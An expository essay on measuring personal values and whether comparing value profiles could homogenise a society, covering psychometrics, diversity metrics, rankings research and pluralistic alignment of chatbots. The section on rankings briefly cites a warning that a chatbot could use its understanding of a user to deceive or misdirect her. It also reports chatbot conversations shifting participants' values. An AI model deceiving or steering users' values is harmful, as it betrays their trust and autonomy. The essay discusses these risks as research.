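# Could measuring and comparing people's values make a society's values less diverse?

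## What a personal value model is and how diversity of values is measured

A personal value model describes what one person values, in scores or words that another person or a computer system can read and act on. Psychologists have made such descriptions from questionnaires for decades. Software can now also make them from a person's messages and conversations, without asking them any questions. Some people fear that once everyone's values can be compared, people and institutions may come to favour some values over others, and a society may end up with fewer kinds of values.

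Marta, an invented bus driver, fills in a questionnaire and receives nineteen scores, which together form her value profile. Each score shows how much more or less important a value is to her than her average value. She scores +1.1 for caring for people close to her, +0.8 for tradition, −0.3 for excitement and novelty, and −1.5 for power over other people. Most of her profile is ordinary. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022) analysed answers from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups and report a median group average of 0.79 for caring and −1.40 for power over people. Her tradition score stands out, because the median for tradition is −0.72. An employer, a dating service or a chatbot with access to her profile would have this information without having met her.

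### Values and how they fit together

*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) distinguishes between values, beliefs and preferences. A value is what a person considers important, a belief is what she considers true, and a preference is what she chooses over something else. Marta may believe that her parish church is three hundred years old, prefer its early service to the late one, and value the tradition it carries on. A new bus timetable could change which service she prefers, but the value she places on tradition would still shape her choices about holidays, schools and funerals.

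Most researchers use the theory of values developed by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who defines values as goals that apply across situations, differ in importance and guide a person's life. His account separates values from beliefs less sharply, since *Understanding values* (Schwartz, 2022) describes values as beliefs too, though ones tied to feeling and directed at goals worth pursuing. He also holds that people are rarely aware of their values until a decision brings two of them into conflict. An explicit model can therefore show people a ranking of their values that they have never put into words.

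Schwartz derives his list of values from three universal human needs: the needs of the body, the need to coordinate with other people, and the need of groups to survive. He therefore expects people in all cultures to recognise the same basic values but rank them differently. The theory's main contribution is its account of how the values relate to each other. An action that serves one value tends to serve some others and obstruct the rest. For example, taking a risky job abroad serves novelty and independence but works against security. Schwartz therefore places the values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other. Openness to change is opposite conservation, and self-enhancement is opposite self-transcendence.

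| Higher-order group | What it emphasises | Values in the group, with finer divisions in brackets |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Independence, readiness for change | Self-direction (thought, action), stimulation |
| Self-enhancement | One's own interests, success and dominance | Achievement, power (over people, over resources) |
| Conservation | Order, self-restriction, preserving the past | Security (personal, societal), conformity (to rules, towards other people), tradition |
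| Self-transcendence | The welfare and interests of others | Benevolence (caring, dependability), universalism (concern, tolerance, nature) |

Three more values sit on borders between groups: hedonism, humility, and face, which means protecting one's public image. They bring the total to nineteen. Schwartz's original theory had ten values, and *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divides the same circle more finely. It compares this circle to a colour wheel, in which each shade runs into the next, so any division into separate values is partly a matter of convenience.

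The evidence for the circle is broad. When Schwartz and Cieciuch pooled their 49 groups, the nineteen values fell into exactly the predicted order, although three groups (Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines) clearly departed from the overall pattern. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, tested 9,590 people in China and again found the nineteen values and the four groups. Comparing average scores across cultures is harder, because the statistical tests in the 49-group study did not support treating them as equivalent. A half-point gap between a Polish and a Vietnamese average may partly reflect differences in how people in the two countries answer such questions.

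### From ratings to a profile

Marta's questionnaire is the PVQ-RR, the revised version of Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire. It has 57 items, three for each of the nineteen values, but never uses the word "values". Each item describes another person in one sentence. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* gives the example "It is important to her to care for nature". Respondents rate how similar that person is to them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me).

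To score a person's answers, the researcher averages the three ratings for each value, then subtracts the person's average over all 57 ratings. This subtraction, which psychologists call centring, corrects for differences in how people use the scale, since some rate nearly everything highly and others only a few things. As an extreme case, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) note in *Deflecting the Value Compass* that a person who rates every item 5 has expressed the same priorities as a person who rates every item 3.

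This example of the arithmetic uses a questionnaire shortened to four values and two invented people, Anna and Ben. Ben rates every item one point lower than Anna does.

| Value | Anna's ratings | Average | Centred | Ben's ratings | Average | Centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | 6, 6, 5 | 5.67 | +1.17 | 5, 5, 4 | 4.67 | +1.17 |
| Independence | 5, 5, 5 | 5.00 | +0.50 | 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | +0.50 |
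| Tradition | 5, 4, 4 | 4.33 | −0.17 | 4, 3, 3 | 3.33 | −0.17 |
| Power over people | 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 | −1.50 | 2, 2, 2 | 2.00 | −1.50 |
| All items | | 4.50 | | | 3.50 | |

Ben's raw averages are lower than Anna's, but their centred scores are identical. Anna may care more about everything, or she may just tick higher boxes, and centring removes the difference in either case. Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, accepts this loss of information because most behaviour involves a trade-off between values, so their relative priority is usually what matters.

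Centred scores always sum to zero, apart from rounding, so one value can rise only if others fall. If Anna answers again a year later and raises only her three power ratings, from 3 to 4, her overall average rises to 4.75 and her centred score for caring drops from +1.17 to +0.92, although her answers about caring are the same. On the full questionnaire, the same change would lower each of the other eighteen scores by only about 0.05, but larger changes would lower them more. Rahman and colleagues saw this effect in an experiment in which 200 adults in the United States gave advice on other people's dilemmas, 150 of them after discussing a dilemma with a chatbot. After the chat, centred scores for self-transcendence fell, although the raw ratings had changed little, because participants had rated other items higher and so raised their own averages. Anyone who read only the centred scores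 would have wrongly concluded that participants had come to care noticeably less about others.

Researchers can build a value model from a questionnaire or infer it from what a person writes. In *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2024) define value measurement broadly enough to cover both, as a function that takes a list of values and data on a person's words or behaviour and returns a number for each value's relative importance. Older programs count words from a fixed dictionary, so a blogger who mentions picking up some money may score higher on power. Ye and colleagues instead use a language model to break a text into short statements that show how the writer sees things. A model trained for the purpose then judges whether each statement supports or opposes a given value, and the program averages these judgements into a profile. Ye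 and colleagues applied the method to 791 blogs. Software can also describe a person's values in sentences, such as "puts family before career", instead of scores. Whether inferred profiles record unusual values as accurately as common ones is a separate empirical question.

### Three measures of diversity

Value diversity is how much value profiles differ across a population. It includes both how many kinds of profile there are and how far apart they are, and no single number measures both well. Three common measures can be calculated by hand for six people whose centred scores for tradition are −2, −1, 0, 0, 1 and 2.

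Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Here the mean is 0 and the squared distances add up to 10, so the variance is 10 ÷ 6, or 1.67. For whole profiles, an analyst can add up the variances of the individual values. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a total of this kind to compare the spread of values in national populations with the spread in language models' answers.

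The average distance between pairs is more intuitive because it is how far apart two people picked at random will be, on average. Six people make fifteen pairs, and their gaps add up to 26, so the average is 1.73. For whole profiles, the gap is the straight-line distance across all the scores. This measure usually rises and falls with variance, but a few people far from everyone else affect it less because it does not square the gaps.

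The effective number of types starts from a sorting of people into kinds. If pᵢ is the share of the population that belongs to type i, the Shannon entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

and the effective number of types is exp(H). Entropy expresses how uncertain one would be about the type of a person drawn at random, and the exponential converts it into the number of equally common types that would leave the same uncertainty. Treat each distinct score in the toy population as a type. One type then has a share of one third and four have a share of one sixth, H is 1.56, and the effective number is 4.76. It falls short of five because the types are not equally common.

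| What happens | Scores | Variance | Average distance | Effective types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | −2, −1, 0, 0, 1, 2 | 1.67 | 1.73 | 4.76 |
| Everyone moves up by 1 | −1, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 | 1.67 | 1.73 | 4.76 |
| Everyone moves halfway to the mean | −1, −0.5, 0, 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.42 | 0.87 | 4.76 |
| People split into two camps | −2, −2, −2, 2, 2, 2 | 4.00 | 2.40 | 2.00 |

The row in which everyone moves up by 1 shows a common shift. The mean rises from 0 to 1, but everyone stays the same distance from it, so all three measures are unchanged. A society in which everybody becomes somewhat more traditional is as diverse as before, though its members may regret the change. Homogenisation is a fall in diversity itself, as when everyone moves halfway to the mean and the variance drops by three quarters. The effective number doesn't register that fall, because the six people still hold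 five distinct positions after moving closer together. When people form two camps, variance more than doubles while the effective number falls from nearly five to two, so someone who looked only at variance would conclude that diversity had increased.

The effective number of types depends on how a researcher separates one type from the next. Zhang and colleagues grouped about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, by the similarity of their values and found five types, with shares of 37.1, 14.4, 24.4, 13.7 and 10.5 per cent. Those shares give an effective number of about 4.5. If the rarest type vanished and its members spread over the other four in proportion to their shares, the effective number would fall to about 3.7. A finer grouping of the same respondents would have produced more types and a higher effective number, so two results are comparable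 only if they sort people into types in the same way. The effective number also changes little when a small minority disappears. In a population with four equally large types and a fifth that makes up 1 per cent, losing the fifth lowers it only from 4.17 to 4.00. Since much of the worry concerns rare values, a researcher would also need to check which types survive.

The same group of people can show both a common shift in their values and a change in how much they differ from one another. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, chatbot conversations moved participants towards personal goals by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the six-point scale, compared with a control group who read a fixed AI-written text. By the next task, the shift had largely faded, but the overall spread of participants' value profiles had shrunk relative to the control group. Participants had become more alike in how sharply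 they separated their top values from their bottom ones, but they had not detectably converged on one ranking. With 50 people per group, the study was better suited to detecting a shift in the average than a change in spread. Because it tested conversations with chatbots, it is only an analogy for the effects of measuring and comparing people's values.

### Held, expressed and rewarded values

A claim that values are becoming less diverse can refer to the values people hold, the values they express, or the values institutions reward. Held values are the priorities people carry from one situation to the next, and they generally change slowly, over years. Expressed values are those that show in a particular answer, letter or conversation, and Schwartz notes that priorities in a given situation may vary around the lasting ones. Rewarded values are those that bring a person a job, money or attention.

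Held, expressed and rewarded values can change separately. Suppose Marta's bus company begins to promote drivers with high scores for achievement and stimulation. The range of rewarded values narrows on the day the policy starts. Once applicants learn of the policy, they write that they thrive on change, and the range of expressed values narrows too. Marta may write this herself and still care about tradition as much as before. The diversity of held values falls only if people like her come to care less about tradition, or if fewer people grow up caring about it. A questionnaire measures held values only as far as people answer it candidly, and they have less reason to be candid when an employer will read the result.

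### The feared chain and three views of it

The fear that explicit value models will reduce diversity rests on a chain of five links.

1. Measure: a questionnaire or a program turns what a person values into a profile.
2. Compare: someone places that profile beside other people's on a shared scale.
3. Rank: people come to treat some profiles as better than others.
4. Select: employers, partners or platforms give advantages to people with the better-ranked profiles.
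5. Adapt: people change what they express, and in time perhaps what they hold, to fit what brings rewards.

None of the links follows automatically from the one before. For example, comparing people's value profiles does not by itself rank them. Every centred profile adds up to zero, so nobody can get a higher total by valuing more things more strongly. To rank Marta above or below a colleague, someone has to apply an outside standard, such as a target profile or a decision that achievement counts for more than tradition. No known study follows a population through all five links, so the evidence for each link has to be judged separately.

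Some people fear that institutions will rank the values they can measure, and that the lower-ranked values will disappear. Defenders of explicit models draw the opposite conclusion, arguing that a system that can measure a minority's values no longer has to treat its members as if they were average. Sceptics argue that the effects that follow measurement are too weak to do much damage, or that a society would be better off without some of the values it might lose.

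## The view that measured values will be ranked and the lower-ranked ones will disappear

Pessimists expect value profiles to be ranked, as school grades and citation counts are. They think people will imitate the profiles that bring rewards, or raise their children to fit them.

No known work makes this whole argument about personal value models. Yun and colleagues, who built software that infers a user's values from a month of chat, warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a chatbot could use its apparent understanding of a person to deceive or misdirect her. That would harm the user but would not make her values more like other people's. The argument below therefore combines research on university rankings, step counters and psychiatric diagnoses with some simple arithmetic. This research applies to value profiles only by analogy.

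### Putting different qualities on one scale

Sociologists call the comparison of different things by a common metric commensuration. The PVQ-RR does this in two ways. It scores one person's tradition and power on the same six-point scale, and it scores Marta's tradition on the same scale as everyone else's. Marta's +0.8 for tradition may come from her attachment to her parish and her grandmother's recipes, and a colleague's +0.8 from his attachment to his old regiment, but nobody could tell that from the scores. Some people would also object to scoring different values on one scale. A believer who refuses to weigh a religious duty against a salary is claiming that the two have no common measure, and scoring both on the same questionnaire disregards her claim.

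In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses an example from the historian Theodore Porter to show what such scales leave out. The English once measured land in hides. A hide was the amount of land that would support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil, and only people with local knowledge could say how big one was. An acre is the same size everywhere, which makes it easy for distant officials to administer, but two soldiers who each receive ten acres may end up with very different livelihoods. Nguyen argues that any large organisation, even a well-meaning charity, needs measures like the acre because its staff must pass information to people who know little about where it came from.

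Researchers already compare value profiles without ranking them. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) represents each profile as nineteen weights, one per Schwartz value, plus a number for how unequal the weights are. The researchers put these figures on a standard scale, calculated the distances between profiles, and used them to pick 152 profiles, eight for each value, that differed from each other as much as possible. But an employer who wanted similar people could use the same distances to find them.

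Grouping people loses further detail. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) describes a method that sorts a society's members into value systems, anywhere from one for everybody to one per person. The method aims for representativeness, meaning that each person's group fits their actual preferences, and conciseness, meaning that the groups are far apart. Pursuing conciseness tends to reduce the number of groups, so a small minority that resembles a larger group could lose its own category before any of its members changed their minds. The method also relies on a single, socially agreed account of how far each option serves each value, so it can represent people who give tradition different weights but not people who mean different things by it.

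### Law schools and published rankings

American law schools are the closest precedent for the rest of the argument. Before *US News & World Report* began to rank them, the schools had no common league table and pursued different missions. Some focused on academic research, some on preparing students for corporate practice, and others on social activism or communities that had few lawyers. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied how the rankings changed this, partly by reading online discussions among prospective students.

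According to Nguyen's summary of their book, *Engines of Anxiety*, the ranking depended most on incoming students' grades and admission-test scores and on graduates' employment rate. A school that admitted local applicants with lower test scores fell in the ranking, and its donations and applications fell soon afterwards. Nguyen says most schools eventually gave up their original missions and reorganised admissions and teaching around the ranking. The range of missions that were rewarded narrowed first, followed by the range that schools pursued.

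Law schools could not simply report their figures to the magazine and otherwise carry on as before. In *The discipline of rankings*, Sauder and Espeland explain why, using two processes from the philosopher Michel Foucault's account of discipline. Surveillance means that outsiders are always watching, and normalisation means that they judge everyone by closeness to one standard. Sauder and Espeland find that these processes work by both coercion and seduction. One dean may despise the ranking and still try to do well in it because applicants read it, while another may come to take pride in a high place.

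Rankings can also create the differences they are supposed to measure. Between 1996 and 2003, a law school's rank significantly affected which school applicants chose and whom the school admitted. Those decisions changed the student body, which then affected the school's next rank. A gap that began as statistical noise could become real this way. If the same happened with value profiles, a preference for one profile could last without a good reason for it.

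A case study of one profession shows how a ranking can reduce variety, but not how often rankings do so. The kind of variety also matters. *Rankings and Diversity*, an article about faculty fears over how rankings will affect diversity in law schools, points out that different groups use the word "diversity" for different purposes. The schools in Nguyen's summary lost variety in their missions, but their students' personal values could have remained as varied as before.

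### When a score replaces a value

Nguyen focuses on how a ranking affects the person who reads it, an effect he calls value capture. In his definition, a person starts with values that are rich, subtle or still forming. Her surroundings, often an institution, give her an explicit statement of some value, usually a simplified or numerical one. She then lets that statement, exactly as given, dominate her decisions in that part of life.

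The last part excludes many ordinary uses of metrics. Someone who wants to work on immigration reform may check a law school's rank because a well-known school would give her influence. She can then weigh that influence against the training in activism that a lower-ranked school offers. She is using the ranking for her own ends, whereas a student who simply wants to get into the highest-ranked school possible is a case of capture. Nguyen says that law school administrators may have followed the rankings only for the money, without changing their own values, but he reads Espeland and Sauder as showing that most students came to care about rank itself.

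Nguyen offers several reasons why people adopt a metric instead of merely using it. Numbers are easy to understand, and people tend to take that ease as a sign of truth. A shared metric also makes it easy to justify a choice to strangers. Clear goals are pleasant, as in a game, where a player always knows what to do and how well she has done it. These reasons can be enough without any material reward. In an example Nguyen takes from the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, the committee behind the United Nations' Human Development Index published its ranking of countries with a long report on how much the ranking oversimplified. Governments largely ignored the report and worked hard to move up the list, although no concrete rewards depended on it.

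Capture threatens diversity because, in Nguyen's view, people ordinarily adjust their values in response to experience. When he began rock climbing, he tried to move up the standard difficulty scale and was miserable. He then looked for climbs he could do with elegance and control, and came home happy. Another climber might have thrived on the difficulty scale or preferred easy routes in beautiful places. If all these climbers had kept to the scale, one way of valuing climbing would have replaced several.

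Nguyen accepts capture for some goals, such as vaccination or cutting carbon emissions, where a precise target shared by millions can be worth the loss of detail. He argues that the problem would remain even if people helped to write the target. At his university, humanities staff agreed to campaign for 5 per cent more posts and a 20 per cent rise in the representation of people of colour. He would have liked to add creativity, but the group had no way to track it over the years. He calls this value swamping. A community that designed its own value questionnaire would face the same pressure to keep only the values that everybody could recognise and count.

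A value profile only partly fits Nguyen's definition. It is an explicit, simplified statement, and people may give it authority. In the study by Yun and colleagues, software showed 20 participants its account of their values, and 13 left convinced that AI can understand human values. That doesn't show that they changed their values to match the account. A profile also differs from a step counter, where more steps always count as better, because neither a higher nor a lower score on a centred profile counts as better. Capture becomes more likely when an app treats one direction as better, for example by showing a percentage match with an ideal partner or employee. Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026) quotes a recent interview in which Nguyen lists technologies alongside institutions as sources of simplified values, but he was not discussing value profiles.

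One form of capture would be hard to detect in surveys. An academic may sincerely say throughout her career that she cares about truth, yet come to judge her papers by how often others cite them. Nguyen calls this application capture, because the metric has changed how she applies the value but not how she describes it. Her answers to the PVQ-RR could stay the same for decades while she and her colleagues came to act more alike. Finding no fall in the diversity of questionnaire answers would therefore not rule out such convergence.

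### People who change in response to a category

The philosopher Ian Hacking studied classifications that carry no score. In *Making Up People*, in the London Review of Books, he argues that people who learn how experts classify them may change, and the experts must then revise the classification. He calls this the looping effect. His main example is multiple personality. Around 1970, a few American psychiatrists began to diagnose it, and unhappy people started to show the expected symptoms. Early patients had two or three personalities, but within a decade the average was 17. The larger number became part of the standard description, and therapists began to draw out more personalities in treatment.

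Hacking claims that in 1955 nobody could live as a "multiple", understanding themselves and dealing with family and employers in that way, and that by 1985 people could. He does not claim that patients were pretending. The label was only part of the cause, working together with the patients, the clinics, television talk shows, the popular belief that childhood abuse caused the condition, and the experts who developed that belief. A label such as "traditionalist" in a dating app would need similar support before people began to live by it.

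He also describes how a measurement becomes a norm. In 1903, American life insurers defined people as overweight if they weighed more than the average insured person of the same age, height and sex. This turned the average into a standard that people could fail to meet. Someone who said that Marta values tradition too much, because her score is well above the median, would be treating the median as a standard in the same way.

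The pessimist can cite the looping effect as a reason to expect people to adapt to their profiles, but the effect doesn't imply that they will become more alike. Hacking regarded people with multiple personality as a new kind of person. He thought the same of "high-functioning" autistic adults, whom nobody could recognise as such until doctors had diagnosed autistic children and some of those children had grown up with fluent speech. People also resist the way they are classified. Doctors treated homosexuality as a medical condition for decades, and then gay pride and the movements before it won back control of the classification. If a society classified its members by their values, some kinds of people might therefore become less common while new kinds appeared.

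### How selection could remove a profile

Value capture and looping both change individuals. A population can also lose diversity while everyone in it keeps the same values for life, if people with some value profiles have more successors than others. A successor might be a child who adopts a parent's values or a recruit who models herself on a successful manager.

Suppose that a share p of the population has a certain profile, and that w is its success, meaning the number of successors per person. Its share in the next round is

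p′ = p × w ÷ w̄

where w̄ is the average success of the whole population, found by multiplying each profile's share by its success and adding the results. Evolutionary theorists know this as a form of the replicator equation. A profile grows if its success is above average and shrinks if it is below.

In an invented town, 0.5 of the people are achievers, 0.3 are carers and 0.2 are traditionalists, and their success is 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8 respectively. Average success is 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.93. The traditionalists' next share is 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 0.93, or about 0.17, and the achievers' is 0.5 × 1.0 ÷ 0.93, or about 0.54. Repeating the calculation gives these results.

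| Rounds | Achievers | Carers | Traditionalists | Effective number of types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.004 | 1.3 |

Traditionalists in this town become a smaller share of the population even though nobody dislikes them or tries to get rid of them. Because they are only 80 per cent as successful as achievers, the number of achievers for every traditionalist rises from 2.5 to 23 after ten rounds. The equation never brings the traditionalists' share to exactly zero, but in a town of 500 people a share of 0.004 is two people, and chance could easily remove them.

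How quickly the traditionalists' share shrinks depends on how much less successful they are. If they are 80 per cent as successful as achievers, the number of traditionalists per achiever halves in about three rounds. If they are 99 per cent as successful, halving takes 69 rounds. Those 69 rounds take more than 1,700 years if values pass only from parents to children and a round lasts 25 years, but 69 years if people copy successful colleagues every year.

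The result depends on three assumptions, and changing any one of them can stop the decline. The first is that all institutions use the same criterion. If half the town's institutions reward the profiles in the order above and the other half reward them equally strongly in the reverse order, each profile's average success is 0.9 and the shares never change. The town then loses no diversity, even though every institution selects by values.

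The advantage must also last. If fashion changes after ten rounds, and traditionalists then have a success of 1.0 and achievers 0.8, ten more rounds bring the shares to 0.48, 0.33 and 0.19, close to where they began. A profile that died out in the meantime would not return this way.

Finally, successors must copy or inherit the values of the people they succeed. Suppose that in every round a fifth of the town's people take their values from somewhere else, such as temperament, books or religion, and always split in the original proportions of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The shares then settle at about 0.63, 0.25 and 0.12, with an effective number of 2.4. Selection has made the town less diverse, but all three profiles remain permanently. If nobody copied anyone, selection would have no lasting effect.

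Success may also depend on how common a profile is. A bus company full of drivers who love novelty may need one who enjoys keeping to the timetable. To represent this, let each profile's success be its original figure minus 0.6 times its current share. The achievers then start with 1.0 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70, the carers with 0.72 and the traditionalists with 0.68. After ten rounds the effective number is still about 2.8, and the shares are close to a half, a third and a sixth, where they settle because all three profiles are equally successful. If the traditionalists became rarer than that, they would do better than average and their share would recover.

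The benefit of being rare has to be large enough to keep a lower-ranked profile from disappearing. In this example, the traditionalists still disappear if the multiplier is 0.3 or less instead of 0.6. The equation also leaves out profiles that did not exist at the start, such as the new kinds of people that Hacking describes.

### Whether people resemble law schools

A critic can reply that the law-school rankings are a poor guide to personal values. The magazine published one list with a top and a bottom, while a person's profile has nineteen scores that sum to zero. Law schools also compete for the same applicants and donors. Marta deals with an employer, a parish, a family and friends, who may want different things from her, and she can keep her profile from most of them. A school can rewrite its admissions policy in a year, but people's held values usually change slowly. Someone unhappy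 with a profile may also be able to change it, which no law school could do with its rank. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025), which infers values from how people rate things, describes its profiles as guesses, since different values can lead to the same ratings. It suggests that people could write their own profiles or change those inferred by software.

The pessimist can reply to the point about nineteen scores that an employer needs only a target profile to rank its whole staff, because each person's distance from the target is a single number. Suppose the bus company wants +0.5 for caring, −0.7 for tradition, +0.8 for novelty and −0.5 for power over people. Marta's scores are +1.1, +0.8, −0.3 and −1.5, so her straight-line distance from the target is 2.2 points. A colleague with +0.7, −0.5, +0.6 and −0.9 is only 0.5 points away.

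Schools have long reduced individuals to a single number in much the same way. Nguyen points out that a teacher's written comments can address clarity and originality separately and take account of the student's goals in life. Administrators and employers wanted something they could read quickly, so schools adopted standard grades. An admissions officer can now sort thousands of applicants by their average grade and reject everyone below a cutoff. The law students whose values were captured were also individuals, and no rule required them to care about rank.

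Letting people edit their profiles can also reduce diversity. Marta could correct a mistaken guess about her values, but she could also delete her tradition score before applying for a job. If many applicants did the same, the values people express would quickly become more alike.

These answers show that institutions could rank people by their values, but not that different institutions would choose the same target, which the arithmetic of selection depends on. Law schools faced one widely read ranking, whereas a hospice, an army and a bus company have reasons to look for different people. Evidence on hiring and matching is needed to tell whether their choices remove values from a society or only sort people into different places. The pessimist's best answer is algorithmic monoculture. If most employers bought the same screening software and left its default target in place, Marta would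 face the same ranking at most of them.

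## The view that explicit models of each person's values protect diversity

Optimists argue that when a chatbot knows nothing about a user, it gives the answer its training made most likely, which usually suits the majority or some average person. They conclude that every such system already relies on a hidden assumption about what people value. A value profile replaces that single assumption with a separate one about each person, which that person can read and correct.

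Most of the research behind this view is in pluralistic alignment, which studies how AI systems can serve people with different values. This research measures which values a system can recognise or express, so it provides direct evidence about how well systems serve minorities but only indirect evidence about whether a society's values will stay diverse.

### How an average leaves people out

During pretraining, a chatbot learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of text. During post-training, developers teach it to follow instructions and give answers people like, often by asking people to compare several answers and rewarding the chatbot for the kind they choose. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that this method aims at the average preference and treats disagreement as noise. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) also warns that pooling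 everyone's preferences may build a single consensus set of values into the chatbot.

Sorensen and colleagues suggest modelling each member of a "jury" of users separately, then combining their scores with a formula that developers choose openly. One family of formulas is

w = [(1/n) Σ uᵢ^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))

where uᵢ is person i's score for an answer, n is the number of people, and α sets how much weight goes to the people with the lowest scores. When α is 0, w is the ordinary average. (When α is 1 the formula breaks down, and the geometric mean takes its place.) As α grows without limit, w approaches the lowest score that anyone gave.

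Suppose ten people score two answers. Nine give answer A a 9 and the tenth gives it a 1, while all ten give answer B a 7.

| α | Answer A | Answer B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (average) | 8.2 | 7.0 | A |
| 1 | 7.2 | 7.0 | A |
| 2 | 5.0 | 7.0 | B |
| No limit (lowest score) | 1.0 | 7.0 | B |

A developer with a model of each person can see that A fails somebody, which its average of 8.2 doesn't show, and can choose a formula that gives the tenth person more weight. In this case commensuration, which pessimists distrust, helps a minority. This approach still has the drawbacks of any common scale, as Sorensen and colleagues accept. Someone also has to choose α, and a developer who cares only about the average can set it to 0.

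### Three ways for a system to be pluralistic

Sorensen and colleagues define three kinds of pluralism. Suppose Marta asks a chatbot whether her widowed mother should move in with her or go into a care home.

An Overton-pluralistic system gives all the reasonable answers to a question. An answer counts as reasonable if some, but not conclusive, evidence supports it, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies that a public finds acceptable at a given time. Such a system would tell Marta that living together keeps her mother close, that a care home offers trained nurses, and that paid help would let her mother stay in her own house.

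A steerably pluralistic system answers from a viewpoint that someone gives it. Given Marta's profile, which is high on caring and tradition, it might suggest moving her mother in and then discuss how to arrange the rooms. If the profile put independence first, the system might recommend paid help instead.

A distributionally pluralistic system gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If half the adults in Marta's country favour living together, 30 per cent favour paid help and 20 per cent favour a care home, the system would recommend living together about half the time. This is useful to a researcher who wants to simulate a survey, but Marta would receive one of the three answers more or less by chance.

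These kinds of pluralism treat rare values differently. Suppose 1 per cent of the population believes a daughter must give up her job to nurse her mother. An Overton-pluralistic system may leave that answer out because so few people agree with it. A distributionally pluralistic system gives it one time in a hundred, mostly to people who reject it. Only a steerable system can give it every time to the people who believe it, if the developers allow steering towards that view.

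The case for personal value models therefore rests mainly on steerable pluralism, which is how *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classes personalisation to one user's values. The other kinds of pluralism don't need a model of the individual. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train one small model to present several perspectives by itself, and matching a population takes only survey data about it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that developers should say whose judgements they are trying to match, since a system could fit a country as a whole but fit a region or subgroup badly.

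Each kind can also go wrong in its own way. A list of reasonable answers can make a weak position look as strong as a well-supported one. Steering by a broad label such as "conservative" can produce a stereotype, and somebody has to decide which views are off limits. A system that copies a population's views will repeat common prejudices more often than rare insights.

### What post-training does to pluralism

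Pretraining should favour distributional pluralism, because a model that predicts text well has to produce each continuation about as often as people write it. Post-training does not require this, so if 60 per cent of people prefer one answer, a model may earn the most reward by giving that answer nearly every time.

To test this, Sorensen and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions to LLaMA, two sizes of LLaMA 2, Gemma and GPT-3, using versions from before and after post-training. They compared the models' answers with people's using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of answers have identical proportions and rises as they diverge. On questions from international opinion surveys, every model moved further from the human answers after post-training. Gemma's distance from American respondents rose from 0.36 to 0.52, twice the distance of 0.26 between American and Japanese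 respondents. On the American questions, GPT-3's distance rose only from 0.40 to 0.42, and on a personality questionnaire its answers moved closer to people's. Sorensen and colleagues advise caution about the GPT-3 results because they could not confirm that the two versions were the same model before and after post-training.

Newer models show the same pattern. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 on seven sets of questions, most of them with known human answers. Post-training made the models' answers a worse match in 20 of the 21 pairings of model and question set. The one exception was a task about random draws from an urn. The paper also measured steering by showing a model examples of one person's answers, or of some other pattern, and asking it to continue. Post-training significantly reduced accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and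 improved it in only 7. On ordinary tests of knowledge and skill, post-training helped more often than it hurt, so the models had not simply become worse at using examples.

Both studies used models that are now outdated. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the comparison on leading commercial systems, because companies often restrict access to the pretrained versions.

Post-training does not reduce every kind of variety. According to the summary in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a 2025 study by Lake and colleagues found that post-training made a model's separate answers more alike, but each answer became longer and so included more perspectives. Overton pluralism can therefore increase while distributional pluralism falls. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows the Olmo 3 models through each training stage and finds that the same method reduces variety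 by different amounts depending on the training data, although it measures variety of output in general and not of values.

Sorensen and colleagues also showed that developers can avoid much of the loss. They collected more than 90 tasks on which people differ or many answers are correct. They then further trained pretrained models to predict each answer in a series from a description of the task and the earlier answers. A model trained this way has to start by spreading probability across all the answers people might give, then narrow that range as it receives more information about a particular person. The resulting models matched human answers at least as well as the pretrained ones in 20 of 21 comparisons, and were usually at least as easy to steer. They generally did worse than ordinary post-trained models on standard tests of ability, so a company would have a commercial reason not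 to switch.

### Fifteen thousand people and twenty-one models

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison to find out how well finished chatbots cover their users' values. Their paper, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, reports a survey by researchers at Meta, Facebook's owner, and was first published in July 2025. The polling firm YouGov recruited 15,000 people for the survey, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

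Each person saw 20 everyday requests to a chatbot, such as one for travel tips, and chose one of four answers to each. For most requests, two answers leaned towards opposite values and a third was balanced. The fourth was the default answer of a Llama model. The main analysis used two scales from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular values. The other runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values.

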